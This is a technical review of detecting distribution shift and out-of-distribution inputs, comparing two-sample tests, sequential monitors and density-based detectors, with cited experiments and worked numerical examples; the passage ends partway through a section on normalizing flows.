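# Density-based and reconstruction-based detection of out-of-distribution data, compared with sample-based tests for distribution shift

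## What is a distribution shift, and what can a detector be asked about it?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The shift is usually not apparent from the model's output. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any image, including an image of an eleventh kind. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods for detecting shifts. A sample-based test compares a batch of new inputs with a stored sample of earlier ones and produces one result for the whole batch. A density-based or reconstruction-based detector learns a model of the training data and scores each new input individually. The score reflects either how probable the input is under that model or how badly the model reconstructs the input after compressing it.

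For example, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a neural network to detect cancer in mammograms. They set its decision threshold on images from a Hologic scanner in Britain, at the point where sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) equalled specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). They then ran the same network on images from an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary. It could still rank malignant images above benign ones, but its outputs had shifted, so the old threshold was in the wrong place. Youden's index, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after they realigned the outputs with those from the Hologic scanner, using no diagnoses from the new site. The Hungarian images also came from a different patient population, so the scanner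 may not account for the whole effect.

A new scanner does not always affect performance this much. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on seven public datasets and tested each one on images from the manufacturer whose scanners produced its training data and on images from another manufacturer. They used a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the unfamiliar scanner, a prostate MRI classifier fell from 0.791 to 0.505, and a chest X-ray classifier from 0.917 to 0.801. Two classifiers for throat-cancer CT scans did slightly better on the unfamiliar scanner, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. A detector can therefore raise an alarm about a real change in the data that does not harm performance. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) likewise note in *Failing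 Loudly* that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the change is often benign.

### Kinds of shift

In this section, x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. The training data come from a distribution p, and the data in deployment come from a distribution q. In-distribution data come from p, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution. A distribution shift occurs whenever p(x, y) and q(x, y) differ, and the right remedy depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed.

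Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x)p(y|x). The usual example is a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also lists changes in imaging protocol and patient demographics. The definition is an idealisation. For example, if new software sharpens the images so that a harmless spot looks the way a malignant one used to, p(y|x) has changed as well.

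Under *label shift*, the classes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained on patients of whom 0.1 percent had the disease. In the clinic, it predicts pneumonia at about that rate for months, and then in January the rate jumps to 5 percent. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

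The probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray still changes. Suppose a sign appears in 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 5 percent of the others. If 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the sign a 1.8 percent chance of having it. If 5 percent have it, the chance is 49 percent. A correction that assumes covariate shift would miss this change because it holds p(y|x) fixed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn that a label-shift correction can also badly damage a classifier's calibration when the shift is caused by a change in the images.

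A shift can also introduce *new classes*. A classifier that learned to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs may be given a case of tuberculosis, a label with probability zero under p. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, since their method reweights the training examples and cannot account for a disease that has none. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic test for new classes, which trains a model on some of the classes in a dataset and then shows it all of them. The term "OOD detection" is not used consistently. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) ties it mainly to new classes and puts covariate shift under anomaly detection. The broader sense of OOD, data from any distribution other than p, includes both.

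One kind of change lies beyond all the methods that work from unlabelled inputs. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure shifts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The total shift splits in two ways:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

Unlabelled inputs carry information only about KL(x). If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the distribution of X-rays stays the same, so KL(x) is zero and the whole shift is in KL(y|x). The classifier's error rate may rise while every detector that uses only unlabelled inputs correctly classifies them as normal.

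### One input or a whole batch

A detector can be asked whether a single input x comes from p or whether a batch does, and a good answer to one question can be useless for the other. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats the single-input question as a hypothesis test on a sample of size one. The null hypothesis is that x comes from p, the alternative is that x comes from some member of a family of other distributions, and the decision depends on whether a function of x crosses a threshold. For batches, *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) starts from two finite datasets and tests the null hypothesis that both came from the same distribution.

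Rabanser and colleagues note that their batch problem becomes anomaly detection when only one new example is available. They also say that their tests cannot decide whether a given input is in-distribution.

A batch can be shifted even when no single input in it is unusual. Suppose a detector models a dataset with ten equally common classes, one of them horses, and receives 100 new photographs of horses from the same source. Each photograph is ordinary, so an input-level detector should not flag any of them. But the chance that 100 independent draws from p would all show horses is 1 in 10^100. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives a similar example from credit card fraud, in which one 75-dollar purchase looks normal but a series of identical purchases at the same shop does not.

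Averaging an input-level detector's scores over the batch can reveal the shift, but only to the extent that the average score for horses differs from the average for the full mix of ten classes. If the two averages are the same, the batch average won't reveal the shift, no matter how many horses the batch contains.

The opposite case is a single photograph of a house number among 999 ordinary pictures of animals and vehicles. A good input-level detector should flag the photograph, but almost any reasonable batch test will miss it because it changes only 0.1 percent of the sample. When Rabanser and colleagues added noise to images to create a shift, the smallest share they corrupted was 10 percent.

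Which question matters depends on what the user can do with the answer. A hospital that wants to send odd scans to a radiologist needs a result for each scan, but to decide whether to recalibrate the classifier after a software update, it needs a single result for the week's scans as a group.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An input-level detector gives each input a number, the *score*, and flags the input when the score crosses a *threshold*. Suppose that higher scores mean more anomalous inputs, and that a detector gives five in-distribution images the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and four OOD images the scores 4, 6, 7 and 9. With the threshold at 5.5, it flags one of the five in-distribution images, a *false positive rate* of 20 percent, and three of the four OOD images, a *true positive rate* of 75 percent. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false positive but leaves only one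 OOD image flagged. Lowering it to 3.5 flags all four OOD images, along with two of the five in-distribution images.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs, and the OOD image has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as less anomalous than in-distribution ones.

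The rates for a sample-based test are counted over batches. If a test flags 50 of 1,000 batches that come from p, its false positive rate is 5 percent. If it flags 600 of 1,000 shifted batches, its *power* is 60 percent. English and colleagues require the bound on false positives to hold for any distribution the two datasets share, and a test can meet that requirement without anyone knowing the distribution. Power is always defined for a particular shift and number of inputs, so the same test may have a power of 99 percent against heavy noise in 1,000 images and 6 percent against faint noise in 20.

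A detector with a high AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be useful, because AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 75 percent of these with a false positive rate of 5 percent. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 75 correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

Some studies add the false positive rate at a demanding threshold for this reason. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried six input-level scores on aerial photographs, with a second collection of photographs as the OOD data. The best score reached an AUROC of 0.773, but at the threshold that caught 95 percent of the OOD images, its false positive rate was 85 percent. For the batch tests in the same study, they reported power, the share of shifted batches detected. AUROC and power measure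 different things, and neither can be converted into the other.

### What each method has to keep

A *two-sample test* compares two samples, while a *goodness-of-fit test* compares one sample with a fixed distribution. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016) compare the two approaches in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*. A two-sample test can do the job of a goodness-of-fit test if the user first generates artificial data from the fixed distribution, but exact draws from a complicated model are often hard to obtain. If the draws are poor approximations, the test rejects even a correct model.

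When the fixed distribution is a fitted model, it never equals p exactly. The hypothesis "this batch comes from the model" is therefore false even for fresh in-distribution data, and a powerful enough test will reject it when the batch is large enough. But the user wanted to know whether the batch comes from p. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) reduce this problem in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* by choosing the threshold with real data. They hold back part of the data from training, draw many batches from it, compute the test statistic for each, and set the threshold so that nearly all of these batches pass. Their procedure accepts batches of any size, including a single input, so one fitted model can be used for both questions.

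These differences decide what has to survive after training:

| Method | Kept for use | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | A reference sample, often with a network that extracts features | The reference sample and the new batch |
| Goodness-of-fit test against a fitted model | The model and a threshold for each batch size | A calibration set (held-out in-distribution data) |
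| Input-level detector | The model and one threshold | A calibration set |

A reference sample is rarely too large to store. For chest X-rays, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used 2,000 images. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, since a hospital may be allowed to share a trained network but not its patients' scans. Using a fitted model instead avoids that problem but introduces any errors in the model's approximation of p.

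### The benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from five datasets of small images. MNIST contains grayscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 × 28 pixels. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced FashionMNIST as a drop-in replacement for MNIST. It has 70,000 grayscale images, the same size as MNIST's, of clothing and other fashion products in ten categories. CIFAR-10, according to its co-creator Krizhevsky, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten equally large classes, including frogs, horses, ships and trucks. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

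In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on one dataset and treat another as OOD. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are convenient to pair because every image in both sets consists of 3,072 numbers. MNIST and FashionMNIST images also match each other in size. But switching datasets changes the classes, backgrounds, colours and cameras all at once, which Almansour and Tonguz list as a limitation of their own aerial comparison. A detector that separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN may be responding to the objects in the images, or only to a difference in smoothness between the two sets.

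## How do sample-based tests detect a shift, and how many inputs do they need?

A sample-based test on images usually works in three steps. It first compresses each image to a short list of numbers, since tests on thousands of raw pixels tend to be slow and weak. It then computes a statistic, a single number that measures how far the new batch is from the reference sample. Finally, it converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. To keep the false positive rate at 5 percent, the user raises an alarm only when the p-value is below 0.05.

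Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of compressing the images. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the training images vary most, and a random projection takes randomly weighted sums of the pixels. The encoder half of an autoencoder maps each image to a short code. The classifier already in use can also compress the images, since its softmax outputs, the probabilities it assigns to the classes, reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to ten.

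Compression can also hide a shift. If two different distributions of images produce the same distribution of softmax outputs, a test on those outputs cannot distinguish them, however large the batch. Rabanser and colleagues consider this very unlikely unless someone constructs the images on purpose.

### Three statistics for comparing two samples

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* compares two samples of single numbers. Let F(z) be the share of the reference sample at or below z, and let G(z) be the same share for the new batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

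Z = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|

Suppose a classifier gives 90 percent of the reference images a horse probability of 0.1 or less, but only 60 percent of the new ones. The gap at z = 0.1 is 0.3, so Z is at least 0.3.

Ten softmax outputs require ten KS tests. If the tests were independent and each used the 5 percent level, 40 percent of unshifted batches would set off at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* limits these false alarms by dividing the level α by the number of tests K. The user raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, here 0.005. The correction is valid for any dependence between the tests, including the dependence that arises here because an image's softmax outputs add up to one.

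The corrected threshold gives a first estimate of how many inputs such a test needs. Against a reference sample of 10,000 images, the largest gap must reach about 0.5 in a batch of 10, 0.17 in a batch of 100 and 0.06 in a batch of 1,000 for the test to detect a shift. Halving the smallest detectable gap takes roughly four times as many inputs.

*Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)* compares all the numbers jointly, so it can pick up a change in how they vary together, which separate KS tests would miss. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues used k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For m reference inputs x and n new inputs x′, the unbiased estimate is

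MMD² = 1/(m² − m) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n² − n) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity within the reference sample, the second is the average similarity within the new batch, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. Without a shift, the terms cancel on average, so the estimate is near zero and sometimes slightly negative.

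A *permutation test* supplies the p-value. It pools all m + n inputs, shuffles them, treats the first m as the reference sample and computes MMD² again. After B shuffles, the p-value, in the form that Maia Polo and colleagues give, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the original) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the original value, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Without a shift, the original division into old and new inputs is equivalent to a random one, so its value should be typical of the shuffles. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so large samples require a lot of computation. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 new images for this reason.

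The third method trains a *domain classifier* to tell the new inputs from the reference inputs, using half of each sample for training and the other half for the test. If there is no shift, the classifier can do no better than chance on average, so the number of held-out inputs it classifies correctly follows a binomial distribution with success probability 0.5. With 100 held-out inputs, half of them new, it must classify at least 61 correctly for a significant result at the 5 percent level. With 10 held-out inputs, it must classify at least 9 correctly after training on only 10 others.

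### Testing a batch against a model

All three methods need a stored reference sample. The *kernelized Stein discrepancy* of Liu and colleagues replaces it with a model of the data. The only thing it needs from the model is the gradient of its log-density, s(x) = ∇ log f(x). Statisticians call s the score function, but it is not an anomaly score. Multiplying the density f by a constant leaves s unchanged, so the method also works for models whose density is known only up to a constant factor.

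The method builds on Stein's identity. For any suitable smooth function g, the average of s(x)g(x) + g′(x) is zero if x comes from the model. Take a standard normal distribution, for which s(x) = −x. With g(x) = 1, the identity states that the average of x is zero. With g(x) = x, it states that the average of x² is one. Each choice of g therefore checks one property of the data, and a kernel k makes it possible to check a very large family of such functions at once. For two inputs x and x′ from the batch, Liu and colleagues define

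u(x, x′) = s(x)ᵀs(x′) k(x, x′) + s(x)ᵀ∇ₓ′k(x, x′) + s(x′)ᵀ∇ₓk(x, x′) + trace(∇ₓ∇ₓ′k(x, x′))

The estimated discrepancy is the average of u over all pairs of different inputs. Its expected value is zero if the batch comes from the model and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. The threshold comes from recomputing the average many times with random weights on the inputs, a form of bootstrap. This threshold is for testing whether the batch fits the model, so a user who wants to test for a shift still has to set one with held-out data.

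### Detection rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these tests on image data, simulating ten shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three shifts added Gaussian noise at different strengths, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images at different strengths. A seventh used adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to mislead a classifier. The other three removed images of one class, combined that removal with medium-strength image changes, or applied such changes to batches containing only one class. The shifts affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images, and the batches had eight sizes from 10 to 10,000 images. All tests used the 5 percent significance level.

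The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected, averaged over all the simulations:

| Representation and test | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
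| Domain classifier, binomial test | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall, and anyone who runs a classifier already has these outputs. The result surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the theory behind the method covers only label shift. The domain classifier was weak up to 100 inputs, as expected, because it had to learn the difference from half of a small batch.

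The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between shifts. When all the images came from one class and some were also rotated, moved and enlarged, the softmax test detected the shift in every run with only 20 images. For the faintest noise, its detection rate was 0.10 with 10,000 images, not far above the false positive rate. The best representation also depended on the shift. With 10 images and strong noise, MMD on autoencoder codes had a detection rate of 0.50, compared with only 0.17 for the softmax test. Each of these figures averages about 30 runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

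Shifts were also harder to detect when they altered fewer of the images. With 100 images, the softmax test detected 64 percent of the shifts that affected every image, but only 25 percent of those that affected a tenth of the images. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 66 percent of the shifts that affected a tenth of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which examines each input separately, may work better when few images are altered.

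The autoencoders in this study only compressed images before a test, whereas a reconstruction-based detector also needs the decoder. The encoder that worked best with MMD was untrained, with random weights, so its reconstruction errors would have been useless.

### Why kernel tests lose power in high dimension

The detection rates above are for tests available in 2018 and 2019, and it was already known that the MMD test can lose power in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the true MMD between two distributions can shrink as dimensions are added, which makes it harder to tell from zero. Some researchers had believed that kernel tests coped well with high dimension, partly because the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of dimensions, but that error can still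 be too large for a test to detect the smaller MMD.

Reddi and colleagues also argued that many earlier simulations had made the task easier in higher dimensions. Suppose the reference data follow a normal distribution centred at the origin, with variance one in every coordinate. If the new data have a mean of 1 in every coordinate, each extra dimension adds evidence of the shift. For a fair comparison, they kept the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as the dimension grew, which here means moving the mean in one coordinate only. The power of the MMD test then fell with the dimension at every kernel width they tried.

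The same shift is much harder to see in the distances the kernel depends on when the data have many dimensions. In d dimensions, the squared distance between two reference points averages 2d, with a standard deviation of 2√(2d). Moving the mean of the new data by 1 in one coordinate raises the average squared distance between an old and a new point by 1. The standard deviation is about 9 in 10 dimensions and about 157 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

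The test's power also depends on the kernel width σ. Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between inputs, a common rule of thumb. Reddi and colleagues found that this width gave the highest power for normal distributions, but larger widths did better for Laplace distributions. Real images are not spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, so neither simulation predicts the power of a test on photographs.

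### What newer kernels have added

Later tests choose the kernel more carefully. A deep kernel compares the features that a neural network extracts from the inputs. The network is first trained on part of the data to separate the two samples, and the test can't reuse that part. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE avoid splitting the data by combining many fixed kernels and calibrating them together.

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) introduces a new test and compares it with several of these. The new test blends every reference input with every new input and adds noise, once with more weight on the reference input and once with the weights exchanged. Without a shift, the two collections of blends have the same distribution. The test measures the difference between them and obtains its p-value by permutation, without training a network.

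Their main image experiment used MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The reference sample contained 200 images of all ten digits, and the new batch contained 200 images with some digits missing. The table gives the power at the 5 percent level over 1,000 runs:

| Test | All even digits missing | 4, 6 and 8 missing | Only 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, median width | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Random-forest domain classifier | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
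| MMDAgg | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| MMD-FUSE | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| The new test | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The median rule does so badly here that the MMD figures from the older study probably understate what a kernel test can do. A better kernel reduces the number of inputs needed, but small changes in class proportions remain hard to detect. No test in the table can reliably detect that a single digit is missing from a sample of 200 images.

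Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales MMD by the size of the two distributions' kernel averages, and the rescaled test had higher power than plain MMD with each of four kernels, including a deep kernel. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) keeps only some of MMD's components and uses the data to choose how many. In one simulation with 1,000 dimensions, this test kept nearly full power at every kernel width tested.

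Two other papers from 2025 reduce the computation these tests need. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* introduces a statistic that is faster to compute but has slightly less power than ordinary MMD with 200 permutations. *Low-Rank Thinning* compresses the samples before the test. It also proves the first finite-sample power guarantees for learned deep kernels.

### Shifts that do no harm

A test becomes more powerful as a user collects more inputs, so smaller differences set off an alarm. This added power does not prevent alarms over harmless shifts and can cause more of them.

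Rabanser and colleagues give two examples of shifts that their tests detected but that did not hurt the classifier. The first uses COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They used the views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference data and those from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data, and the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. The second is the standard division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had taken to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

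To separate harmful from harmless shifts, they proposed having an expert label the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new distribution. If the deployed classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This needs some labels, but far fewer than checking the whole batch. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) instead reproduce the observed shift on older, labelled data and measure the model's performance there. This requires knowing whether the population changed or the software that prepares the inputs developed a fault, because both can produce the same shift in the data.

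### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call a covariate shift harmful if the deployed classifier can no longer be expected to generalise to the new data. Their test, Detectron, trains further classifiers of the same kind, each of which must agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.

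A classifier trained to disagree with the deployed one can freely change the labels of new inputs that lie outside what the training data cover, but where the training data determine the labels well, it can hardly change them without also making mistakes on the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues put fitting the training data first by weighting the disagreement term so that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right. They train up to five of these classifiers in turn, each to disagree on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed classifier.

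The statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of the models disagrees. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this statistic when the procedure is repeated on 100 held-out in-distribution samples of the same size. A second version replaces the disagreement rate with the entropy of the models' averaged predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are.

Detectron needed far fewer inputs than the older tests. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the entropy version detected the change of hospital in 97 percent of batches of 10, compared with 42 percent for deep-kernel MMD and 16 percent for the softmax test. With 50 inputs, the softmax test came close to Detectron, at 87 percent. The shift was harder to detect on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection that imitates CIFAR-10. With 50 images, Detectron detected it in 92 percent of batches, an ordinary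 ensemble of classifiers in 68 percent, the softmax test in 12 percent and deep-kernel MMD in 5 percent, which is no higher than its false positive rate. With 10 images, the ensemble and Detectron were almost equal, at 33 and 35 percent.

All three datasets in these experiments contained shifts that lower a classifier's accuracy, so the results establish Detectron's power against harmful shifts but not how often it flags harmless ones. Training new classifiers for each batch also takes more computation than running KS tests on existing outputs. If training runs too long, the new classifiers learn to disagree with the deployed one on almost every input, with or without a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues add that the test may miss harmful shifts when the deployed classifier belongs to a family of models too limited for its task.

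### Monitoring data that keep arriving

A deployed model receives data continuously, and each repeated test is another chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs an independent test every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. The simplest remedy is another Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent level by the number of planned reviews. With 52 reviews a year, each test uses a level of about 0.001. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) applies this correction in a monitor that raises an alarm only when the shift has made the deployed decision worse than an alternative by more than a set tolerance.

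Sequential tests avoid a fixed schedule by accumulating evidence from one input to the next. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends one such method, called a conformal test martingale. This method computes a p-value for each new input from how unusual the model's prediction error is compared with errors on calibration data. Without a shift, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The method tracks a number called wealth, which starts at 1 and can be multiplied by 1.5 − p after each input. This factor is above 1 when p is below 0.5, and it averages exactly 1 if there is no shift. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise the wealth above 100. Without a shift, the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1 percent, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

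An ordinary martingale of this kind also reacts to harmless shifts. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the calibration data to account for mild changes in the inputs, so that only shifts the reweighting cannot correct for raise an alarm. In one experiment on medical spending data, the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended, and only the ordinary version raised an alarm.

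On three datasets in which the relation between inputs and labels changed, the weighted version needed between 116 and 190 observations on average to detect the change. An earlier method that tracks the model's errors directly, with the same 1 percent limit on false alarms, needed between 537 and 803. Both methods need the correct label of each observation, which a hospital may learn only months later, if at all.

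*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs fewer labels. It has a second model label most inputs and uses a few correct labels to estimate and remove that model's bias. It raises an alarm when the deployed model's average error since deployment is demonstrably above its original level plus a tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor. Monitors that use no labels need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check.

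In a test on CIFAR-10 images with slowly increasing noise, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error crossed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images raised its alarm at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The new monitor therefore needed about 160 labelled and 2,400 unlabelled images after the error had become too high, even with a permitted false-alarm probability of 25 percent.

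## How does a density model become a detector?

A density model assigns a probability density to any input, so it can score inputs one at a time. The user fits a model p_θ to the training data, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and flags a new input x when

log p_θ(x) < λ

The user sets the threshold λ from a calibration set. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target false positive rate of 5 percent, λ is about the 50th lowest of their log-likelihoods.

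In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues trace this rule to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop wanted to know when a neural network in industrial use would give unreliable outputs, and he demonstrated his procedure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar and colleagues report that each input consisted of 16 numbers, and that a model fitted to four classes of data detected inputs from a fifth.

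The rule needs some justification, because infinitely many regions of the input space hold 95 percent of the probability (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). For a standard normal distribution, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 is one such region, and everything outside the interval from −0.06 to 0.06 is another. Thresholding the density selects the region with the smallest volume.

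Flagging inputs with low density p(x) is the best choice if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to classification. The lemma states that the most powerful test between two known distributions compares their densities at x. Evenly spread OOD inputs have a constant density, so only p(x) matters in that comparison. Real OOD photographs are not spread evenly, so the rule is not guaranteed to be the best choice for them.

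Researchers usually fit the model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing θ to maximize the average log p_θ(x) over the training examples. As Duarte and colleagues explain, a model with unlimited flexibility would do this by concentrating all its density on those examples. A threshold based on the training examples would then flag every new input. Setting the threshold on held-out data prevents this. It keeps the false positive rate close to its target even when the model fits poorly, but the poor fit then leads to missed OOD inputs. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) add in *The Signal in the Noise* that balancing false positives against missed inputs would require examples of OOD data, which users rarely have.

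### A worked example

Imagine a detector that uses two measurements of each image, brightness and contrast, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, their correlation is 0.8. A two-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ has the log-density

log p(x) = −log(2π) − ½ log|Σ| − ½ d²(x), where d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here the first two terms add up to −1.33, and d² is (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.36. In two dimensions, the chance that d² exceeds t is exp(−t/2), so 5 percent of in-distribution images have a d² above 5.99. The threshold is therefore λ = −1.33 − 5.99/2 = −4.32.

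| Brightness, contrast | d² | Log-likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.11 | −1.88 | accepted |
| (2, 2) | 4.44 | −3.55 | accepted |
| (1, −1) | 10.00 | −6.33 | flagged |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the mean as (2, 2) in ordinary distance, but the detector flags it because bright images with low contrast were rare in the training data. Separate 5 percent limits on the two measurements, at ±1.96, would do the opposite, accepting (1, −1) and flagging (2, 2).

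### Kernel density estimates and Gaussian mixtures

A single Gaussian is too simple for most data. A *kernel density estimate* instead places a small bump K, usually a Gaussian of width h, on each of the N training examples and averages the bumps. In d dimensions,

p(x) = 1/(N hᵈ) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The user only has to choose h, and the formula gives the estimated density exactly. But the detector has to compare each new input with all N training examples, so it must keep them. Duarte and colleagues also warn that such methods often fail in very high dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 cells in two dimensions but 10^16 in 16 dimensions, where even a million training examples would leave almost all of the cells empty.

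A *Gaussian mixture* replaces the N bumps with a weighted sum of a few Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. Its likelihood can be computed exactly and quickly, without storing the training examples. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) added Gaussians during training until the mixture represented the normal states of a system. They then used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. But for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, each full covariance matrix has 4.7 million free entries, and estimating it takes more than 3,072 images. If each Gaussian needs that many images, a dataset of 60,000 can support fewer than 20 Gaussians.

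### Neural density models

An *autoregressive model* puts the pixel values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the image is the product of these predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This likelihood is exact. A detector already has the whole image, so a network such as PixelCNN can compute all the terms in one pass. Detection doesn't require generating an image, which is slow because the model has to produce it one value at a time.

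A *normalizing flow* uses an invertible network f to map an image x to a noise vector z = f(x) of the same size. The noise has a simple density p_Z, usually a standard normal, and the change-of-variables formula converts it into a density for images:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The Jacobian matrix ∂f/∂x contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Its determinant measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. In one dimension, f(x) = 2x moves neighbouring points twice as far apart, so the density at x is twice the noise density at 2x.

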